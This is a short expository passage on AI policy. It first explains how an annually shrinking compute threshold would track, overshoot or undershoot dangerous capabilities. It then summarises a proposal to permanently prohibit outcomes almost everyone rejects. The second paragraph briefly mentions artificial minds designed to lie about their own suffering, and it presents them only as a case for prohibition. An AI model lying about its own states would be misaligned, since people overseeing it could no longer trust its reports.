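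A compute threshold could fall automatically by default. Suppose a law divides its limit of 10²⁵ operations by three every year unless regulators choose another figure. If the computation needed for a dangerous capability also falls threefold a year, the limit stays accurate. If it falls sixfold a year, the limit is 4 times too high after two years, whereas a fixed limit would be 36 times too high. If it falls only 1.5-fold a year, the adjusted limit is 4 times too low after two years and applies to models that should be exempt. Their developers would have good reason to ask regulators for a review and show them the evidence.

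Some rules may deserve to be permanent from the start. *carving up the future* proposes agreeing first to prohibit outcomes that almost everybody would reject, such as an immortal sadistic dictator or artificial minds designed to lie about their own suffering. A short list of prohibitions would leave most choices to later generations and newcomers. The people who came first would still have written the list, though, and the paper concedes that some of the items may prove less obvious than they seem.
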